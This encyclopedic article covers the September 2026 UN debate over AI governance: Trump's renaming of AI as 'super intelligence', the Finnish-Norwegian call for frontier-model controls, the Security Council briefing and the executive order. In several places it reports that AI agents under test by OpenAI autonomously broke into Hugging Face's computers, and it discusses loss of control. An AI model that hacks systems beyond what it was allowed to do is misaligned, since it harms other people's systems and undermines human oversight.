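# Trump's "Super Intelligence" speech and the push for AI safeguards at the UN, September 2026

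## The week at the United Nations and the terms used

Each September the leaders of the UN's member states gather in New York for the General Assembly's general debate, a series of non-binding speeches. In 2026 its main subject was artificial intelligence (AI). On 22 September US President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence" and that it rejected any global control of it. That same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, a group of more than 20 political leaders and the heads of leading AI companies called for common safeguards. They and Trump disagree about whether states should set shared rules for the most capable AI systems, and about who could enforce them.

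The debate ran from 22 to 28 September. Speakers from 194 delegations took part, including 113 heads of state or government, according to Shang (尚, 2026) in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, a report on the closing session for China's Xinhua news agency. AI came up in 128 speeches, more than climate change or human rights did. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it, the Center on International Cooperation noted in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

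### How AI reached the top of the agenda

By the autumn of 2026, AI models wrote most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told diplomats that week that four years earlier such a model could barely write a single line of code, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. In July, a UN panel of scientists estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, The Straits Times reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

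In July, AI systems that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call. Trump replied two days later that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The Associated Press noted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that the exchange came before the US midterm elections in November, and that many American voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education. On 16 September Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of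 Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

### The order of events

- 19 September: Trump wrote on his Truth Social platform that liberals wanted the "decimation, or destruction" of AI and that he would not let it happen. He also announced a government "AI Force", without explaining it, according to AFP's *Trump says he will create 'AI Force'* (2026); Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, covered the same post for Fortune.
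- 21 September: Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal for mandatory testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a new international institution. On the same day the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in.
- 22 September: Guterres opened the speeches with his farewell address, in which he asked for more oversight of AI and said that killer robots (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) must have no place in the future. Trump spoke less than an hour later, Boston 25 News reported, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology.
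- 23 September: The UN Security Council met on the risks of the most advanced AI. Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, addressed it, as did officials from the United States and China.
- 24 September: Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House for talks on trade, security and AI, followed by a dinner with technology executives, according to Hürriyet Daily News, in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).
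- 29 September: Trump had lunch at the White House with a larger group of executives, among them Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said afterwards that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

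News reports differ on how many countries stood behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal (hereafter "the joint call"). dpa-AFX counted 22 in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The published text carries 22 names, but two are Finnish (the president and the prime minister) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, the EU's executive. That leaves 20 countries, including Iceland, Kenya, Singapore and Australia. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The text remained open for more leaders to endorse.

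### What the General Assembly and the Security Council can require

The UN Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, divides power between the two bodies very unevenly. In the General Assembly, all 193 member states have one vote each. The Assembly may discuss almost anything, but it can only make recommendations on matters outside the UN's internal business, so a state that votes for a resolution on AI safety and then ignores it breaks no law. The Assembly's decisions on internal business do bind members. It sets the UN budget and each member's share, and it can create new UN bodies. It can also approve the text of a treaty and invite states to join, but the treaty binds only states that ratify it.

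The 15-member Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, though much of what it issues is only advice or a statement of concern. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII, which allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force once it has determined that something threatens the peace. The Council also used Chapter VII in resolution 1540, of 2004, to require every country to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to groups such as terrorists.

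Five of the Council's 15 seats are permanent and belong to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Assembly elects countries to the other ten for two-year terms. The Stimson Center remarked in *AI on the Agenda* that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. A decision of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Binding action on AI through the Council would therefore need both Washington and Beijing to vote for it or abstain. The two countries also have most of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China, according to the UN scientists' July report, which The Citizen summarised in *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

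The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. France held the Council's monthly presidency in September and used it to call the session of 23 September, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The session was a briefing, a format for hearing speakers. It ended without an international agreement, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

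The Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, and Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024 (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A third debate, in September 2025, was largely about military uses of AI and how it could help or harm peace. The Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 session as the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

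As Secretary-General, Guterres runs the UN's staff, and the Charter lets him bring to the Security Council's attention any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. He cannot require any state to do anything, so beyond these powers he relies on persuasion.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI as a whole, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. Member states decided to set them up in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology agreed in September 2024. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly's record of the resolution (2025) shows that it passed without a vote.

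The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

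The panel's members gather and weigh existing research on what AI can do, whom it helps and what harm it may cause. They write one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," so the members can tell governments what the evidence supports and lay out options, but they do not tell them which to choose. They do not make rules or inspect companies. UN officials provide staff and logistics but have no say over the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

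The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The brief of 21 September was the Panel's first on a single topic. The Panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, explains that, in keeping with its mandate, the Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options and recommended none.

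The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of at most two days where governments talk with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The resolution lists safety, human rights, human oversight and help for countries with little AI capacity among the Dialogue's subjects. The UN formally launched it on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, and scheduled the first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The second is planned for New York in 2027. The two co-chairs of each session produce a non-binding summary. The 2027 co-chairs are also to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether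 the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

The Assembly restricted both bodies to AI outside the military. Autonomous weapons, the killer robots of Guterres's speech, therefore fall outside their remit.

### Frontier models, agents and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies in spring may no longer qualify by autumn. The signatories of the joint call did not give a technical measure for the term or say what level of ability should trigger government action.

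An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Given a goal, it takes a first step, such as running a program or opening a website, then uses the result to choose the next step, and may continue for hours. A chatbot instead answers a question and waits for the next one. The same model can do either job, depending on the software around it. The difference matters for safety because an agent's mistake can change files, spend money or reach other people's systems before anyone has read what it was doing.

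Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop what an AI system does. The Scientific Panel defines it slightly more broadly, as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. With "reliably", the definition also covers a system that people can halt once but cannot be sure of halting again. Neither definition requires the system to have already done great harm or to intend harm.

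### Binding and voluntary rules

States or companies are legally required to follow a binding rule, but they may abandon a voluntary commitment. Binding rules on AI can come from a national legislature or government, a treaty, or a Security Council decision. Chinese national rules, for instance, require clear labels on AI-generated content. Treaties and Council decisions primarily bind states, so a state that accepted an international rule on testing would normally still have to pass or apply its own law before the rule bound a company such as OpenAI.

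Most AI agreements between governments before 2026 were voluntary. Three international AI summits, organised by Britain, South Korea and France, led only to non-binding pledges, as WSOC-TV noted in *AI's double-edged sword*. The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary.

The joint call is a political statement and puts no legal duty on the 20 countries or on any company. Its signatories want "mandatory" testing of models before release, and The Korea Times, in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight*, described them as urging binding safety measures. Governments would still have to negotiate and enact any resulting testing rules.

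## Trump's case against global control of AI

Trump turned to AI near the end of a 45-minute speech, after a series of complaints about the UN. He attacked "globalist bureaucrats whom nobody ever elected" and said that his administration had stopped the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, from creating a global carbon tax. He urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court and claimed "a right to remain a sovereign nation", according to *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (Griffing, 2026). Immediately after that line, he rejected global control of AI as another attempt by an international body to take powers that, in his view, belong to states.

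### The AI passage of 22 September

The United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Trump said. (Griffing's transcript has "global scheme"; Tulsa Today and the Associated Press have "globalist".) He announced the new name, on the ground that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and went on to defend the rejection. RedState (2026), a conservative site, transcribed most of the passage. The fullest wording of his lines about people who warn of AI is in Wonkette's *Trump Tells UN Which Words Have A 'B' In Them*, a hostile piece on a satirical blog. Trump gave five reasons:

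- Global control would infringe the sovereignty of states. He made this point mainly through what came before it, the complaints about taxes, courts and migration.
- Whoever wins the AI race "wins", and the United States leads China "by a lot".
- The gains are too large to put at risk. He would not "stifle growth" of something that many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet.
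- Existing law is enough. His government had already used the Justice Department "very powerfully" on this subject, he said without naming a case, and other law enforcement bodies could step in too.
- Those who warn about AI have been wrong before. The "very same people" had predicted that "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming", and the same group had come up with what he called the Russia and Ukraine hoaxes.

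Trump conceded that every major new technology brings challenges and said AI is "actually amazing, but we have to be careful". He said law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to do that", but in the next sentence he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The two promises are consistent only if the first is about crimes and the second about development in general. His social media posts from the preceding days support that reading.

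### The posts before the speech

After Amodei's essay of 12 September, Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". In the same post, he wrote that his administration already had great "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Trump's long post of 19 September, which announced the "AI Force", contained most of what he later said in the speech. According to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, the government would "cherish" the industry, "help it, and watch over it", while "looking for BAD" through the existing criminal and civil courts. He wrote that AI might come to make up as much as 25% of US GDP. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* noted that he likened the force to the Space Force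 of his first term and said an AI "czar" would lead it, but gave no timetable and named no department.

Trump had also made the climate comparison before the speech. He wrote that opponents had first attacked data centres, had "largely failed" once communities noticed higher salaries and lower taxes, and had then moved on to AI itself. He listed this last among the "Hoaxes" he blamed on Democrats, which included Russia, Ukraine, global warming and his two impeachments, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Announces 'AI Force'*. On Monday, the day before the speech, he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint.

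### What his officials added

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the Security Council a more orderly version of the argument on 23 September. He said the United States supports international talks on new technology, but they "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as reported in Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026). He saw no reason to pause development. He said Americans' elected representatives would legislate and regulate for Americans, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

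Kratsios also said Washington had worked with the leading developers on testing new models, set up clearinghouses where organisations coordinate repairs to software flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He called the overall approach "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers need not ask the state before trying something new. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

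None of this was new policy. Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same in September 2025, in a speech of under five minutes that the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised as firm and respectful. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit, where the government spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Kratsios recalled in his speech there that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

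Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported his remarks on sovereignty at a session on American AI exports in India. He said a country is sovereign in AI when it owns and uses the best available technology for its own people, and that it should not wait to adopt it until it has tried and failed to build everything at home. A country that follows this advice keeps the right to make its own AI laws, but it depends on a foreign company for the models, which its officials may have little means of checking.

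The administration does not reject all regulation. At a meeting of technology ministers from the G7 group of rich democracies, Kratsios warned against undue burdens on innovators but accepted that "complete de-regulation" would not fully deliver AI's benefits, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country must protect itself if AI does harm. He added that the technology is "going to happen" anyway, so the United States should lead and benefit from it, Mint reported. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, told CBS News that fears that AI threatens humanity are overblown and that development should continue with some caution.

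Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its allies were isolated in wanting faster AI development without ground rules from governments, and that even Xi sounded different. She is right about the isolation, but Kratsios did invite other governments to write ground rules for their own territories. In the joint call, he objects to rules that countries would set together and to any requirement to test a model before release.

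### Leadership and growth

AI may differ from industries in which a latecomer can copy the leader and catch up, because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. A developer that is ahead can therefore use its best model to get further ahead. A state with a lasting lead might turn it into military or economic power that no rival could match. On these assumptions, a rule that slowed American companies by a year could give China a permanent advantage. This is the best reading of "whoever wins, wins", and Rubio's remark strengthens it, because if someone will build the technology anyway, American restraint only changes who builds it.

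That is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that slows both countries equally, since an equal delay would not change the lead. It works against a shared rule only if China would break the rule and nobody would find out in time. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, and the people warning about AI dispute that.

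The argument from growth also has a serious form. At the economy's present size, 25% of US GDP is more than 7 trillion dollars a year. If AI brings anything like that, or speeds up medical research, then delaying it would harm people, even if nobody can identify them. But we can't tell from the size of the gains how much of them a given safeguard would forfeit. Some weeks of testing before release would postpone a small part of the gains, while a long halt might forfeit a great deal. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also supports caution as well as speed, since a technology with effects on that scale could do harm on that scale.

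### Sovereignty and the scholarly case against global rules

The UN could not have imposed AI rules on the United States, which can veto Security Council resolutions and stay out of any treaty. When Kratsios raised the same objection in 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that the UN was making no "top-down power grabs" and that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

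Trump's shipping example shows that the worry still has some substance. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, member states apply its standards to any vessel in their ports, so that ships from countries outside the treaty gain no advantage. A carbon charge would therefore have affected American shipowners even if Washington had refused to accept it. Similarly, if the signatories of the joint call agreed on mandatory tests, an American AI developer would have to pass them or leave those markets. But each of those countries would be regulating for its own people, as Kratsios told them to do.

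Scholars have made a more careful case against uniform or centralised rules. Part of their case is that nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best. When countries try different rules, others can compare the results, whereas a mistake in a single world rule would affect every country. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, because rules written around worst cases block benefits that nobody can foresee. He made an exception for inventions when someone can make a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. Much of the disagreement between the two sides at the UN is over whether the most capable AI models fall under that exception.

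Another objection is that companies may shape the rules to their own advantage. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to gain control of their own regulation and use it to keep competitors out. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for elaborate safety tests more easily than a start-up can, so their requests for common standards deserve some suspicion.

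Global control of AI could also concentrate power dangerously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed policies that would limit powerful AI to a few approved parties, because such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. They preferred to strengthen society's defences, for example in cybersecurity. The economist Bryan Caplan feared in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that world government could make tyranny permanent, because people under a global dictatorship would have no free neighbours to flee to or compare themselves with.

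These are strong objections to a world authority that licenses AI models. They are much weaker against shared reporting of accidents, another request in the joint call, because reports would give every country more evidence for its own experiments. They apply partly to uniform testing standards, which could entrench large companies but could also save a small one from taking 20 different national tests.

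### Prosecution instead of advance rules

Trump's reliance on the Justice Department has a respectable basis in legal theory. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared legal action after harm with safety rules set in advance. He argued that liability works better when a company understands its risks better than officials do, because the threat of paying for damage makes it use that knowledge. He thought advance rules work better when the company could not pay for the damage or would probably avoid being sued.

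Developers know their models far better than any government does, which favours Trump's approach. Other features of frontier AI count against it. The damage from a large disaster could exceed everything a company owns, and a court cannot reverse deaths. Serious crimes also usually require intent, but according to OpenAI's disclosure, its models acted autonomously when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

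Officials' discretion over AI developers is also a problem. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model, Roytburg reported. The ability to take such steps already gives officials considerable control over developers. Without published rules, however, a company cannot easily predict what would lead the government to act against it, or whether a rival would be treated the same way.

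### The climate comparison

The 12-year figure comes from a report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published in October 2018. The IPCC estimated that human activity had warmed the world by about 1°C since pre-industrial times, and that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. To keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by around 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, which was then 12 years away.

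The figure was both a date for cutting emissions and the early end of a range for crossing a temperature threshold. The authors did not predict that everyone would die. The Associated Press made the same point in a fact check carried by Boston 25 News, noting that the report's authors expected more dangerous extreme weather and wrote that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over 82 years. Trump's version more closely matches a January 2019 statement by the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. She later said she had not meant it literally.

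Trump's other climate claims also fail. The planet has warmed by 0.45°C in the past 12 years, according to US government data cited by the Associated Press, so nobody changed the name "global warming" to hide cooling. The IPCC has had "climate change" in its name since its founding in 1988. Experts dispute his claim that "nobody was dead", and some estimates of deaths from a warming world run into the millions, according to a CNN fact-check relayed by Wonkette. In *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, Kovac (2026) also called it false to claim that climate warnings have not come true.

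The 2018 forecast has held up well so far. Researchers now expect the long-term breach of 1.5°C within the next few years, the Associated Press reported. Even the prediction that Trump attributed to the scientists could not have failed by September 2026, because 12 years from 2018 is 2030.

He exaggerated the AI warnings in the same way. He said critics claim that "AI is going to kill us all", whereas the UN scientists had warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. In both cases Trump presented a risk as a certainty, which is easier to mock. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that Trump and Guterres had both distorted the matter, one turning it into "a science-fiction movie" and the other into "a nonissue".

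### Whether they are the same people

Guterres has called both climate change and runaway AI existential threats, and several European leaders who signed the joint call also favour strong climate policy. But many of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who build it and who did not write the 2018 climate report. Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed a slower pace in September, Roytburg reported, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fears overblown. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on 8 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News.

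Not all of them belong to Trump's political opposition, either. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him in 2024. Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House chief strategist, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

### When past false alarms count against a new one

Trump's comparison does contain a sound idea: people who often raise false alarms deserve less trust. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much less:

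odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

A poor record can make someone's warnings worthless, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before they spoke. Suppose you put the chance of a disaster at 1%. If a careful expert gives a warning in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of cases where it is not, her warning multiplies the odds by eight and raises the chance to about 7.5%. An alarmist gives one in 80% of cases either way, so his warning leaves the chance at 1%. Trump would therefore need other evidence to show that AI is safe enough to "only encourage".

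A record of past warnings is also informative only if the warnings came from the same people, or at least from people using the same methods, were real predictions whose deadlines have passed, and did not fail because people acted on them. Scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. States agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, and the layer began to recover. That recovery does not discredit the scientists. Warnings of human extinction are a special case, because no one would be left to record that such a warning had been right. Every one we can look back on has therefore either failed or not yet reached its deadline, however good its reasoning.

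The climate warning that Trump chose came mostly from people other than those warning about AI, and its 2030 deadline has not passed, so it is weak evidence about the AI warnings. A better example for a critic of the AI companies is GPT-2, an early text-writing model. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was a research leader, held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it. OpenAI released it that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Because the same people gave a warning about the same technology and the harm did not appear, there is some reason to discount their hunches about the next model. It is a small reason, since OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, and it has no bearing on events that have already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

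## What renaming AI "super intelligence" means

For decades before Trump's speech, researchers had used the word "superintelligence" for a machine that did not yet exist. The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966).

Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine than itself, which could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

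The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible. If progress gets harder faster than the designers get smarter, or if every new design has to wait for factories and slow experiments, the explosion stops. But the machine only has to excel at AI research, so the process could begin well before any machine met Good's full definition. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good as saying that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, and it would have been a fairer example for Trump to cite than the climate report.

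Most researchers now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, and lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples. Chess programs have beaten world champions since 1997, but they do not qualify because they can only play chess. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, which ends in the early 2030s.

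Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. His executive order of 29 September uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system, including an email spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

### Trump's reasons

A week after complaining at the UN that "artificial" sounds fake, Trump said the name "artificial intelligence" was "like fake news" and that he would start calling the media "artificial news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. He also said "super intelligence" was "much more accurate".

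Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, made a version of the first complaint in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He wrote that the word "artificial" had a pejorative air, and that his own group had preferred names such as "complex information processing". "Artificial" can mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light, or it can mean imitation, as in artificial flowers. Anyone who hears it as "imitation" may well underrate these systems. A proof is just as good when an AI model writes it, and a break-in does just as much damage when an AI agent carries it out.

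This is a better argument against the old name than for the new one. The replacements Trump considered were all flattering. Hindustan Times reported that in the days before the speech he ran online polls on "Supreme", "Superior" and "Extreme Intelligence", and dropped "Supreme" because it was losing badly, which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court. Public opinion gave him a reason to want a flattering name. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

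### Whether the new name is more accurate

The order argues more carefully than Trump did that the new name is accurate. It says today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use.

The historical claim is wrong. The researchers who introduced the term, in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They also expected a truly intelligent machine to improve itself. Ten years later Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The founders expected more capable machines than engineers have built even now.

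The claim about present abilities is partly right. The best models' mathematical proofs are a large step towards scientific creativity, the first item on Bostrom's list. By late 2026 these models could also work in more subjects than any one person could master.

The models were weaker in general wisdom. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July showed technical skill that few people have, but their judgement was poor enough that an employee would be dismissed for it. The best models also still got wrong some questions that most people find easy, especially about pictures, and did worse than professionals on most ordinary freelance projects. Because they were superhuman in some fields but worse than a competent person in others, they did not meet Bostrom's definition, let alone Good's.

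Even people with a commercial reason to announce superintelligence spoke of it in the future tense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The wording of the order itself is hedged, describing systems that "increasingly represent" a new era as capabilities improve. Guy Zidkia, the head of a company called mylo AI, told Giella that the new term acknowledges the direction of a technological revolution already under way, which is fair as a description of a trend.

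But the order applies the name to everything in the legal definition, including spam filters. All of these systems are artificial because people made them, but only a few are "super", and only at some tasks.

### What a president can rename

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on the evening of 29 September. Under the order, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents.

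A president can order this change because he directs the executive branch and can decide what terms it uses in its own documents. But only Congress can change the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, because it is part of a statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. The firm suggested that they might keep the old wording when citing existing laws and contracts.

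A potentially more important clause of the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of frontier systems. He also had to assess whether this definition should replace the existing one for AI. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not say whether the draft will be public.

A new definition would have practical effects because many other rules depend on the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* pointed out that agencies use the old definition in contract terms, reporting duties and grant programmes. If Congress replaced it with one that covered only the most capable models, a duty to report the use of AI might no longer apply to an older program that helps decide who gets a benefit. A broader definition would bring more products under the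 same duties. The same analysis said the legislative package could also try to override state AI laws, though the order does not mention this.

Congress is unlikely to adopt the new name. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

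### The attempt to bind companies

Trump has since tried to extend the name beyond the government. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but named no penalty. On 28 November, annoyed that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", he announced that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, would soon make the new name "mandatory", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

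The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors, so it has no authority over the words a television host uses. It can put pressure on companies in some ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes. One statute lets it define terms and treat a similar but confusing term as misleading. Its staff could also issue guidance or question companies that keep the old word in their filings. A binding requirement, however, would probably need formal rulemaking, including an analysis of the cost to companies, and the SEC could then face a First Amendment lawsuit for compelling speech.

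The SEC would have a hard time defending such a rule. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), US courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, but describing a company's software as "super" is neither factual nor uncontroversial. The rule would also seem inconsistent with the SEC's decision in 2024 to fine two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, since it would require companies to describe quite ordinary programs as super intelligence.

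### Who took up the word

At the UN, Trump said of the name, "Let's see if I have any power", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026), which was sympathetic but predicted the name would not stick. Executive branch officials and agencies did adopt it. Kratsios used the term at the Security Council the next day. Trump's promised "AI Force" became the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". By 9 November the SEC was describing a roundtable as being about data "in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable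 Data* (2026).

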